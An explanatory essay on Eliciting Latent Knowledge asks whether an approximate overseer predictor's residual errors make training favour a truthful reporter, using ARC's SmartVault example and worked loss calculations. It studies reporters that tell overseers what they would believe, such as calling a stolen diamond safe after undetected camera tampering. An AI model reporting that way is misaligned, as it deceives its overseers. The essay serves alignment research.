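# Whether an overseer predictor's remaining errors push AI training toward truthful reporting

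## What is an overseer predictor, and why might its mistakes favour truthful answers?

An overseer predictor is an AI model that answers questions by predicting what its supervisors would say. It may result from a common training method in which people, sometimes helped by other AI systems, judge a model's answers, and developers adjust the model until its answers agree with the judgements. A model can reach agreement by answering truthfully or by predicting the judgements, and as long as the supervisors judge correctly, nobody can tell from the answers which it is doing. On questions where the supervisors would be fooled, a truthful model contradicts them, while an overseer predictor repeats their mistake.

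Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, fear that ordinary training will produce an overseer predictor. One reason to doubt this is that a careful overseer is hard to predict. A model that predicts imperfectly will give wrong answers during training, including some on questions that a truthful model would have got right. Training is meant to reduce wrong answers, but it is an open question whether it would reduce these by making the model truthful.

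### The vault and its reporter

The usual illustration is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and moving parts that no person knows how to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The AI system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes in a camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

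Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the picture. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a false image, produces the same reassuring picture as one that stops the thief. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the false image correctly unless its internal calculations reflected the tampering in some way. That information is the "latent knowledge" in the report's title, and the problem of getting it out is called ELK.

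The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the model, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, developers can let a weak AI run the vault, so that people understand everything that happens and can label the correct answers. The overseer is whoever supplies the labels, whether one person, a team, an AI model or some combination. Developers hope that a reporter trained on the easy cases will keep answering truthfully in the hard ones.

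### Three ways to answer the same question

To show what else the training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities describing how each depends on others. The two networks can differ. For example, the overseer's may have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's may have no such variable and instead record what occupies each point in space.

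A truthful reporter translates from the predictor's model of the world to the overseer's. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and sets the overseer's variable to match. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator.

An overseer simulator, which ARC calls the human simulator, is a reporter that uses little of what the predictor has inferred. It takes only what the overseer would see (the earlier footage, the list of actions and the predicted later footage) and applies the overseer's reasoning to produce the overseer's answer. Its output is what the overseer would believe after watching, whereas the truthful reporter's output is what the overseer ought to believe.

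An approximate predictor has the same target as the simulator, but it uses shortcuts learned in training instead of running the overseer's reasoning. These shortcuts rely on features of the footage and actions that usually go with one verdict or the other. The closest match in the ARC report is a reporter that does "the best inference it can" in the human network, because perfect inference would take too much computation. Simulators and approximate predictors are both overseer predictors, but only approximate predictors make mistakes about the overseer.

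Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. A thief uses flaw 9 to hide the theft of a diamond. A casual observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. Now suppose that the overseer is a patient team that tests for all hundred flaws. It finds that flaw 9 was used and records that the diamond is gone. The truthful reporter gives the same answer because the theft is part of what the predictor inferred. The simulator also gives it, after a hundred tests. An approximate overseer predictor whose shortcuts cover only the flaws that mattered most often in past examples, and not flaw 9, answers that the diamond is safe. If training never corrects such answers, they are residual errors.

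Now suppose the thief used something the overseer has never heard of. ARC's example is a fact about transistors that lets someone corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. The team runs its hundred tests, finds nothing, and records that the diamond is safe.

| How the thief disabled the camera | Overseer's verdict: is the diamond there? | Truthful reporter | Overseer simulator | Approximate predictor |
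|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw 9, which the overseer finds | No | No | No | Yes |
| A transistor effect unknown to the overseer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The transistor attack is the reason to want a truthful reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, illustrates it with two worlds that have identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A simulator gives the same answers in both, so if the transistor attack appears among the training examples, the truthful reporter, not the simulator, disagrees with the label. In Flaw 9, by contrast, the label is correct and the approximate predictor fails to predict it, which favours the truthful reporter.

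### What training responds to

Developers measure how much the model's answers disagree with the labels using a number called the training loss, which is higher when they disagree more. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the model's adjustable numbers, moving each in the direction that would reduce the loss. The truth affects the loss and these changes only through the labels.

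Regularisation adds a penalty on some property of the model itself, such as its complexity or its running time. Developers then minimise

loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number they choose to set the penalty's weight. The loss, any such penalty and the habits of gradient descent together create training pressure, a tendency for the model to move from one way of producing answers toward another.

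If the overseer never errs and the simulator is perfect, the truthful reporter and the simulator give the same answers on every training example, so their losses are equal. Only a penalty or some quirk of the optimiser can then determine which one training selects. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties, including one on computation time, and for each described a conceivable situation in which training might still favour the wrong reporter. The tie assumes that the simulator, or something close to it, makes no mistakes in training.

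### Where the idea came from

Christiano considered the same choice in posts from earlier in 2021, which contrasted an "intended" policy that answers honestly from the model's picture of the world with an "instrumental" policy that gives whatever answer earns a low loss. He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, a model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to predict their labels, while honest answers require extra machinery to translate its picture of the world into human language. Second, when people mislabel an example, only the instrumental policy fits the mistaken label.

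The second reason assumes that the model predicts people well, and Christiano recognised that it might not. A mistaken label pushes the model toward the instrumental policy only if the model understands why people made the mistake; otherwise the instrumental policy gets that example wrong too. He also suggested a more elaborate labelling process that uses machine-learning systems as assistants, reasoning that a model cannot easily represent or simulate another model as large as itself. His main aim then was to make the instrumental policy more complicated to specify, but his suggestion already contained the idea that an overseer might be too hard for a model to imitate.

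The December report contains an objection to this idea. Christiano and colleagues grant that nobody can do perfect inference in a realistic human network, since the world contains problems as hard as breaking encryption. They therefore replace the perfect simulator with a reporter that does its best, and argue that its imperfection would not put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a human operator has tampered with the camera through a software flaw, and the predictor correctly expects the footage to look normal. Then the AI must have been able to identify the flaw, they reason, and a reporter doing its best with human concepts would identify it too. If the predictor missed the tampering, the truthful reporter would also miss it. In both cases, no training example favours the truthful reporter.

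That reasoning holds only if the reporter can run a search about as good as the predictor's. The report leaves open the possibility of a clever dataset on which the truthful reporter would save enough computation for training to favour it. In a reply to a reader, ARC explained that some inference problems are too hard to solve, so it might be possible to create data on which the simulator does badly because of inference mistakes. The truthful reporter might do better on the same data, since it can reuse inference that the predictor has already carried out. ARC added that a real proposal would have to describe how to produce data containing arbitrarily hard inference problems, but it did not offer such a proposal.

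### The argument step by step

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A strong overseer is costly to run. Developers need labels for only a limited number of questions, so they can spend far more on each label, in people's hours and in computation, than a finished reporter can spend on each answer.
2. A reporter that anticipates the verdicts therefore cannot repeat the overseer's reasoning in full. It has to guess, using shortcuts.
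3. Some of the guesses fail, and some still fail after training has improved the shortcuts as far as it can.
4. A truthful reporter would have matched many of the verdicts that the shortcuts miss, because a strong overseer is usually right and the predictor has often worked out what happened.
5. The residual errors therefore add to the approximate predictor's loss without adding as much to the truthful reporter's, and training may move the model toward truthfulness.

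Because the pressure toward truthful answers comes from the labels themselves, developers would not have to find a penalty that distinguishes honest models from dishonest ones, which ARC's proposals repeatedly failed to do. Better oversight would also help in two ways, at least in favourable cases. A team that tests for a hundred flaws is harder to imitate than a casual observer, and it is more often right.

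"Many", "usually" and "may" carry a good deal of the weight, though, and the argument can fail in four places.

The predictor's errors may be too small to favour truthful answers. If thieves nearly always use one of ten familiar flaws, a shortcut that tests for those ten will agree with the patient team almost every time, however laborious the team's full procedure is. The size of the errors depends on how often the laborious part of the overseer's reasoning changes the verdict, which may be rare even if that part takes a lot of work. The truthful reporter also gains no advantage on problems that are too hard for it to solve.

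Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator instead. Each time something like the transistor attack fools the overseer, training penalises the truthful reporter for a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simulator can copy any systematic error and so reach a lower loss than a truthful reporter. An approximate predictor copies only the errors it can predict, but overseers' errors may be among the easier things to predict. For example, a very simple rule is that overseers will say it is safe when the picture looks normal. The argument therefore depends on whether correct verdicts that are hard to predict outweigh wrong ones that are easy to predict.

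Even if many errors remain, truthful reporting is not the only way to reduce them. The model might learn better shortcuts. A reporter that tested for fifty flaws instead of ten would make fewer errors without being more honest. Or the model might work out what really happened and use that as its best clue to the overseer's verdict, but depart from the truth wherever the overseer is likely to be wrong. Such a reporter would get flaw 9 right but still call the diamond safe after the transistor attack.

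The last difficulty is that gradient descent may not reach a truthful reporter, even though one would have a lower loss. Gradient descent makes small changes to the existing model. If that model is a reporter built out of shortcuts, there may be no small change that makes it both slightly more truthful and slightly more accurate, while adding another shortcut lowers the loss immediately. Rare errors make this worse, because examples that seldom appear contribute little to the average used to calculate each change.

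## When does a truthful reporter have a lower training loss than an approximate predictor?

The simplest training loss is the share of questions on which a reporter disagrees with the label. Suppose that every question has a yes/no answer and, for now, that the AI system knows the correct one. Write T for the true answer, O for the overseer's verdict and H for the approximate predictor's answer. A truthful reporter answers T, so it disagrees with the label whenever the overseer is wrong. Its loss is P(O ≠ T), the probability that the verdict differs from the truth. The predictor's loss is P(H ≠ O), and the truthful reporter's advantage is

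P(H ≠ O) − P(O ≠ T).

Truthfulness therefore has the lower loss when the predictor gets the overseer wrong more often than the overseer gets the world wrong.

### Missed verdicts and copied mistakes

Some questions raise both losses. If the overseer gives a false verdict and the predictor fails to foresee it, the predictor must have given the true answer, because there are only two answers to choose from. Both reporters then say the same thing and both disagree with the label. Taking these questions out of both probabilities leaves

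P(H ≠ O and O = T) − P(H = O and O ≠ T).

The probability on the left is the chance that the overseer reaches a correct verdict that the predictor misses, such as the patient team's discovery of flaw 9. The one on the right is the chance that the overseer makes a mistake that the predictor copies, such as the team's verdict after the transistor attack. On every other question the two reporters give the same answer, so their losses are the same.

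In an invented example, the overseer errs on 200 of 10,000 questions. The predictor fails to predict 500 of the overseer's verdicts, of which 480 are correct and 20 are mistaken.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor matches the verdict | 9,320 | 180 | 9,500 |
| Predictor misses the verdict | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The truthful reporter disagrees with 200 labels and the predictor with 500, so the truthful reporter matches 300 more labels, a difference of three percentage points. On the questions where the two reporters differ, the predictor misses 480 correct verdicts and copies 180 mistakes, which gives the same difference of 300.

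The predictor could close this gap while still making some errors. If it learned to predict 300 of the 480 correct verdicts it now misses, it would disagree with 200 labels, the same number as the truthful reporter. The gap would also close if the overseer made 300 more mistakes and the predictor predicted them all, since the predictor and the truthful reporter would then each disagree with 500 labels.

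### When the AI is mistaken too

A real AI system does not know every answer, so a truthful reporter can only give its best estimate. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable answer. The truthful reporter discussed here is honest in their sense. They prove that in suitable environments the two properties coincide once the AI is capable enough, provided that its observations determine the answer. When an honest answer is false, the AI's mistake adds to the truthful reporter's loss.

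Suppose the AI is mistaken about m of the 10,000 questions, and the overseer makes the same mistake on s of them. Each shared mistake brings the truthful reporter back into agreement with the label, since both have given the same false answer. The truthful reporter therefore disagrees with the label on m − s questions where only the AI is wrong and on 200 − s where only the overseer is wrong. Its lead over the predictor is

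500 − (200 + m − 2s) = 300 − m + 2s.

If the AI and the overseer never err on the same question, the truthful reporter's lead disappears when the AI is wrong on 300 questions, or 3%. If their mistakes are statistically independent, it disappears at about 313. If they share 50 mistakes, it disappears at 400. Shared mistakes lower the truthful reporter's training loss without making its answers more accurate.

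It also matters whether the AI knows the answers to the questions where the predictor errs. In the extreme case, all the AI's mistakes fall among the 480 correct verdicts that the predictor misses. The truthful reporter must then answer more than 180 of those questions correctly to outnumber the mistakes that the predictor copies from the overseer. Verdicts that rest on knowledge the AI lacks don't help the truthful reporter, however hard they are to predict.

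### Why the predictor has to fall short

No truthful reporter can have a lower expected training loss than the best possible predictor. Such a predictor would use everything the AI knew to choose the verdict most likely to match the label, so it would differ from the truthful reporter only when its own answer was more likely to match.

Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that gets one point for matching its evaluator and none otherwise. They call the evaluator's mistakes "learnable" if, for some question in training, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Every optimal agent is then dishonest on such questions, because the answer most likely to earn the point is not the one it believes. Even a few such mistakes are enough, since optimal agents by definition give up no points.

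Friedl and colleagues' theorem describes the limit in which an approximate predictor becomes perfect, and it does not cover a predictor that falls short. They assume that agents make the best possible use of their models of the world, and they do not explore whether one agent might reason better than another because it has more computation. The argument from residual errors depends on limited computation. In the 10,000-question example, the predictor misses 480 verdicts even though the AI knows the answers and the overseer is right 98% of the time. Using the truth as a clue would have predicted those verdicts correctly, and a combined policy would begin by using it that way.

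### Confidence can reverse the order

A count of disagreements doesn't distinguish hesitant wrong answers from confident ones, but developers usually train models with a loss that does. Under log loss, a reporter gives a probability to each answer, and its loss on a question is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the recorded label. The loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is 0.02 nats when q is 98%, 0.69 when q is 50%, 3.9 when q is 2%, and infinite when q is zero.

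A truthful reporter that was always certain would therefore have an infinite loss as soon as the overseer made a mistake. It has to hedge. Suppose again that the AI knows every answer and that the overseer errs 2% of the time, and let the reporter give 98% to the truth on every question. Its average loss is

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.098 nats.

A predictor that is wrong 5% of the time, and assigns 95% probability to its preferred answer on every question, has an average loss of about 0.199 nats. The truthful reporter's average loss is about 0.1 nats per question lower.

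Now suppose the predictor is less confident about the verdicts it is likely to get wrong. On 90% of the questions, it gives the correct answer a probability of 1. On the remaining 10%, it gives each answer a probability of one half, so it is wrong half the time. Its error rate is still 5%, but its average loss is only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069 nats. This is lower than the truthful reporter's loss, even though the predictor gets two and a half times as many verdicts wrong.

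| Reporter | Verdicts missed per 10,000 | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, 2% doubt on every question | 200 | 0.098 |
| Truthful, one-in-a-million doubt on every question | 200 | 0.276 |
| Predictor, 5% doubt on every question | 500 | 0.199 |
| Predictor, certain on 9,000 questions and undecided on 1,000 | 500 | 0.069 |

These two predictors are the extremes of what a 5% error rate allows. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) reviews two older limits, which together show that a yes/no prediction with error rate e leaves between 2e and −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of uncertainty. If a reporter's stated probabilities are accurate, its average log loss equals this remaining uncertainty. A 5% error rate therefore allows any loss from 0.069 to 0.199 nats, and a 2% error rate allows any from 0.028 to 0.098.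 These ranges overlap, so error rates alone do not determine which reporter has the lower log loss.

To reach the lowest loss in its range, the predictor must be able to express different degrees of doubt. Hu and Xing derive a tighter limit for a classifier with only two possible outputs. If yes and no are equally common and the error rate is 5%, their formula gives a minimum loss of about 0.168 nats, well above the truthful reporter's 0.098. The predictor can get below the truthful reporter's loss by being unsure about a small group of questions and certain about the rest.

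In the vault, a predictor with shortcuts for ten familiar flaws might detect that a plan touches unfamiliar software and lower its confidence. This would keep its loss small even though it could not determine what the patient team would find. But if flaw 9 left footage and actions that no shortcut flagged as unusual, the predictor would be confidently wrong. An answer given with 99.9% confidence incurs a loss of 6.9 nats when the label contradicts it, ten times the loss from a 50% answer. So rare, well-disguised failures can favour truthfulness more under log loss than a count of errors would suggest.

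A truthful reporter that is certain the diamond is gone may still report 98% to allow for the overseer's mistakes. If it gave the same answers but allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of such a mistake, its loss would rise to 0.276 nats, higher than either predictor's. It breaks even with the uniformly unsure predictor when it allows a chance of about one in 20,000. It could also lower its loss toward 0.028 nats by hedging mainly on questions where the overseer was likely to err, but it would then be using knowledge of the overseer to shape its answers. When it is unsure of the facts themselves, it can vary its confidence from question to question and remain honest.

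A similar gap between accuracy and loss arises in research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) relates the stronger model's improvement to its "misfit", a measure of how much it still differs from those labels. According to the paper, accuracy should improve as misfit grows, but no theorem guarantees this.

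### The price of a more complicated reporter

A lower loss on the questions may still not be enough if the truthful reporter is more complicated. One way to put both costs in the same unit is the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that permits the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine sending the overseer's labels to someone who already has the questions. The sender first describes a reporter, then describes the labels with the reporter's help. The total length is

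bits to describe the reporter + bits to describe the labels, given the reporter.

The number of bits needed to encode the labels is the reporter's total log loss, converted from nats. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this "two-part code" and notes that a model that takes more bits to describe must save correspondingly more bits in encoding the data.

Christiano used round numbers to illustrate the choice between honest and instrumental reporters. Both would use the same world model, to which he assigned a trillion bits, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. He assigned 10,000 bits to the honest reporter, which has to connect the world model to human language, and 2,000 to the instrumental reporter, which predicts a complex labelling process. The honest reporter therefore needs 8,000 more bits in his example. Nobody has measured the corresponding numbers in a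 trained model.

An advantage of 0.1 nats per question, like the truthful reporter's lead over the uniformly unsure predictor, equals 0.144 bits. At that rate, the truthful reporter makes up its 8,000 bits of extra complexity after about 55,000 questions. With an advantage of 0.01 nats, it would need about 555,000. It would never catch up with the predictor that knows which verdicts are doubtful, and after 55,000 questions its deficit would have grown from 8,000 bits to about 10,300.

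Those numbers are a problem for the argument, because verdicts that are too hard to imitate also take a lot of work to collect. If each verdict took one hour, 55,000 of them would take one person about 27 working years. A more elaborate overseer may increase the truthful reporter's advantage per question but reduce the number of questions over which that advantage can add up.

The complexity gap could be smaller or larger than 8,000 bits. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger considers it very plausible that a world model containing people would already hold most of the information about language that an honest reporter needs, so the reporter could reuse it with little added complexity. This would be harder if the model represented people as collections of neurons, where nothing corresponds neatly to the meaning of a sentence. If the model instead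 contained a ready-made account of human reasoning, copying it might also bring in human biases. Hubinger mostly compares models with no loss on the data, so in that analysis which one training favors depends only on their complexity. When the predictor has residual errors, the models also differ in loss, and that difference can offset the difference in complexity.

Christiano and colleagues give a reason the gap might be much larger. When developers build a bigger predictor, describing the overseer's reasoning takes no more bits, but describing how to translate from the predictor's concepts may take more. If the predictor models a room as atoms or fields, using that model to answer "How many people are in the room?" may require translating through several layers of physical detail. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how complicated the translation could become.

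### Why a fixed preference eventually loses

If the reporter stays the same, the difference in description length counts only once, while the difference in loss recurs on every question. If the truthful reporter takes *C* more bits to describe but saves *a* bits per question, its total description is shorter once the number of questions exceeds *C*/*a*. A larger *C* only increases the number of questions needed.

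The same reasoning applies equally against truthfulness. Suppose developers made the honest reporter 8,000 bits simpler than the predictor, and the predictor had an advantage of 0.029 nats per question, as it does when it knows which verdicts are doubtful. The honest reporter would stay ahead for about 193,000 questions and then fall behind. Christiano warned that even a small advantage for the instrumental policy would eventually dominate in a large enough dataset. A preference for honesty can still outweigh some mistakes. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter could be learned from 10,000 examples, training could tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000.

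More refined theories let the price of complexity grow with the data, but slowly. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Peter Grünwald explains that for a model of fixed size this price generally grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, while the cost of describing the data typically grows in proportion to the number itself. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the same comparison to a simple but misaligned solution and a more complex, aligned one with a lower loss. They consider a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over possible models and revises it as data arrive. Leaving aside smaller terms, the learner switches to the more accurate solution when

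n / ln n > complexity gap / loss gap,

where n is the number of observations. Their measure of complexity is lower for solutions that occupy a broad, flat region of the loss. With an invented complexity gap of 100 and a loss gap of 0.1 nats, the switch comes at about 9,100 observations. With a loss gap of 0.01 nats it comes at about 117,000, so a tenfold smaller advantage needs nearly thirteen times as much data.

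Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions a Bayesian learner would consider most probable, but they cite an experiment in which training followed the predicted order. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a simpler solution that worked for new relationships, then settled on a more complex one that memorised the relationships seen in training. This supports the idea that a solution with lower loss can displace a simpler one as training proceeds, but the more complex solution generalised less well.

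Many regularisers behave differently from a one-off cost. In the pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues provide, the penalty is added to the loss on every question, so collecting more questions multiplies both. Truthfulness wins only if

advantage per question > λ × (truthful reporter's penalty − predictor's penalty).

If the truthful reporter's penalty is 8,000 bits higher than the predictor's and its loss is 0.1 nats lower, it can have the lower total only when λ, the weight on the penalty, is below about 0.0000125 nats per bit. With a larger λ, the predictor has the lower total at every dataset size. A penalty on computation time could instead favor the truthful reporter. If the truthful reporter were faster because it reused the predictor's inference, it would save time on every question, which might outweigh a small disadvantage in loss.

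All these crossovers are calculated with the predictor's loss held fixed, but more data can lower that loss by making more shortcuts worthwhile. A shortcut that takes 100 bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per question saves only 50 bits over 5,000 questions, which is too little to justify including it, but 200 bits over 20,000 questions, which is enough. By the time there is enough data to offset a truthful reporter's disadvantage of 8,000 bits, the predictor may include many such shortcuts, and the truthful reporter's advantage of 0.1 nats may have shrunk or disappeared.

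## How many mistakes is an approximate predictor left with?

An approximate predictor replaces the overseer's slow reasoning about each question with one quick calculation. Machine-learning researchers call this amortisation. Developers do a large amount of work once, when they train a network on many problems that slow reasoning has already answered, and the network then answers each new problem directly.

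### What a quick answer loses

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this loss for one kind of network. A variational autoencoder generates images from a small set of hidden variables, and training it requires working out which values of those variables probably produced each image. The slow way is to search for the best description of every image separately. The fast way is to train a second network, the encoder, to output a description at once. Let log p(x) be the score that perfect inference would earn on image x, L[q*] the score of the best description the slow search finds, and L[q] the encoder's score. Then

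log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because descriptions must take a simple mathematical form that may not fit the truth. The second is the amortisation gap, the error added by answering at once instead of working out each case.

| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap with a larger encoder |
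|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |

The amortisation gap grew as the images became harder to model. The gap was much larger for photographs partly because each holds about four times as much data as an image of a digit, but even per unit of data it was about seven times as large. The gap also depends on the encoder's capacity, and was 43 nats when Cremer and colleagues fitted a linear encoder to a model of the digits. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes refining the network's quick answer for each case with a short search.

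Larger encoders overfitted and did worse on images outside the training set. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason. A reporter that goes over the same few thousand verdicts many times could likewise memorise them. It would then have no residual errors in training, however badly it predicted the overseer elsewhere. The argument from residual errors therefore works only if the reporter keeps getting fresh questions, or has more questions than it can memorise.

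### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Some verdicts are unpredictable because they depend on chance, and others only because predicting them takes too much work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to separate the two. They let V stand for the set of models that a limited reasoner is able to use, and write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach when it predicts Y from X. The usable information that X carries about Y is the improvement over predicting without X:

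I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. By the ordinary definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. A reader who can't break the cipher can use almost none of it. Decryption increases the usable information without adding any information in the ordinary sense.

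Now let X be the footage and actions, and O the overseer's verdict. With unlimited computation, the lowest possible loss is H(O | X), which reflects only whatever chance there is in the verdict. A limited predictor loses at least

H_V(O | X) − H(O | X)

more than that, and this difference is what the argument from residual errors has to work with. It can only shrink or stay the same as the predictor gets more computation, because a richer set of models still includes all the old ones. It is zero if a shortcut always ends up where the overseer's long reasoning does.

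A truthful reporter instead takes as input the calculations the AI system has already made to predict the footage. These come from the same footage and actions, so they contain nothing new in the ordinary sense, but they may contain far more usable information about what happened. However, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an internal representation may encode an answer in such a tangled form that a limited reader can extract very little of it. If the calculations encode the theft that way, translating them is hard work.

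### Charging for computation time

An overseer simulator has to run inference through the entire human network to answer even one question, whereas a truthful reporter might only need to look up where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues considered exploiting this difference by penalizing or capping computation time.

The predictor's size is an obstacle, as it is with a penalty on complexity. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question truthfully may require visiting very many of them, and a simulator that took a fixed amount of time would be faster.

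But a simulator that does the best inference it can will always benefit from more time, and a larger predictor does more inference that the truthful reporter can reuse. The truthful reporter's advantage could therefore grow with the system. It may also help that running a Bayes net forward from causes to effects is easy, while working backward from an observation to its best explanation can be very hard. A predictor that has followed a plan forward may already have the tampering in its calculations, while a simulator that starts from the footage has to infer it. However, the simulator also receives the plan, so it doesn't always have to work backward.

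Christiano and colleagues replied to their own proposal by saying that the inference needed in training may be easy enough. The simulator only has to solve the problems that change the labels, and it may be well able to solve these.

Making the problems harder doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a person operating the vault writes a message, encrypts it and shows the cipher text to the camera, and the question is what the message says. The operator can supply a correct label. Neither the simulator nor the AI system can break the cipher, so the simulator gets the answer wrong and a truthful reporter has no decrypted text to look up. Both reporters fail, so the problem favours neither. Even with problems that were hard only for the simulator, truthful translation would have to be the easiest way to save time, easier than trimming the simulator.

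### The errors that count

A residual error favours truthfulness only if the overseer's verdict is correct and the truthful reporter reaches it too.

| Case | Overseer | Approximate predictor | Truthful reporter | Favours truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar flaw | Right | Right | Right | No |
| Flaw 9, which the AI system has identified | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| A cipher that only the operator can read | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |

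The third kind of case can remove much of the truthful reporter's apparent advantage. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the truthful reporter led by 300. If half of the 480 correct verdicts that the predictor missed were like the cipher, the lead would fall to 60.

The best-effort simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe never gets flaw 9 wrong, because it searches about as well as the predictor did. A reporter with only a small fraction of the predictor's computation may well miss the flaw. The number of errors that count depends at least as much on the size of that fraction as on how hard the overseer is to copy.

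### Cheaper ways to anticipate the overseer

A predictor of verdicts may need neither the overseer's full reasoning nor the AI system's full model of the world. Christiano and colleagues describe an intermediate model while discussing a different penalty, which would catch a dishonest reporter by comparing its answers across many situations and looking for correlations that make no sense in a single consistent world. To fake the right correlations, the reporter needs information about where human beliefs are wrong, and repeatedly checking this against the full predictor would be slow. The reporter might instead use a model only slightly better than the human one. If the human network has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, a thousand runs of the intermediate model involve about two billionths as many nodes as one pass through the predictor.

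A model twice the size of the human one might capture most of what a model a trillion times the size captures, because disagreements with human belief probably vary a great deal in size and a modest improvement would catch the largest ones. But it could also account for the fact that repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory can corrupt the part next to it, and still miss every attack stranger than that. Training examples that contain those attacks would then expose its errors.

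The argument is stronger in one respect when applied to verdicts, a use Christiano and colleagues did not have in mind. An intermediate model only has to predict what the overseer will find, rather than represent everything the AI system knows. If the overseer is a casual observer, a small model of the vault is enough. The remaining errors come from discoveries the overseer makes that the intermediate model can't predict, so there may be hardly any if the overseer's abilities are modest.

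A reporter might also reuse the AI system's existing model of people, as Christiano's earlier posts suggested. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the reporter jointly with the predictor. They set the possibility aside because a reporter could learn to model people on its own, so preventing the reuse wouldn't solve their problem. The reuse matters more for residual errors, because it lets the approximate predictor use some computationally demanding inference that the AI system has already done, just as the truthful reporter does. How much this helps depends on the overseer, since a model of what a guard would say on seeing the footage is quite different from a model of what a team with AI assistants would conclude after a week.

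Christiano and colleagues make two suggestions that would widen that distance. Developers could train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, which would leave the system unsure what its evaluators can do. They could also use questions that are as laborious as possible for a dishonest reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues offer no method for writing such questions beyond asking highly skilled people to invent them case by case.

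### A bigger budget buys a stronger overseer

Developers can use extra computation to improve the overseer as well as to reduce the predictor's errors. Christiano and colleagues assume that the help people get from AI assistants grows with the budget for training the system. Suppose training the system takes as much computation as generating a trillion answers with it. If developers set aside 1% of that computation for labeling, they could spend the equivalent of a million answers on each of 10,000 labels, or 100,000 answers on each of 100,000 labels.

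A stronger overseer of this kind isn't necessarily more complicated to describe. If its AI assistants are copies of the system, or share most of its parameters, the system already contains much of their knowledge. But it can't do the work of a million of their answers while producing one of its own, so computation time looks like a more promising source of difficulty than complexity.

The extra work may not change many verdicts. *OSReward* (2026) tests AI models that judge whether other AI systems have completed tasks on a computer. Thinking for longer raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and barely raised the scores of the best ones. Using extra computation to examine new evidence, or to search for flaws that nobody had considered, might help more than deliberating longer over the same material.

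### How well models predict human raters

For years, developers have been training overseer predictors called reward models. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train other models.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, where users' votes showed the preferred answer. They then trained the models further on smaller preference datasets and tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. With the largest of those datasets, about 800,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 66.8% of the votes correctly and the 72-billion-parameter model 68.9%, after an adjustment for the length and formatting of the answers. The tenfold increase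 in size therefore reduced the error rate from about 33% to 31%.

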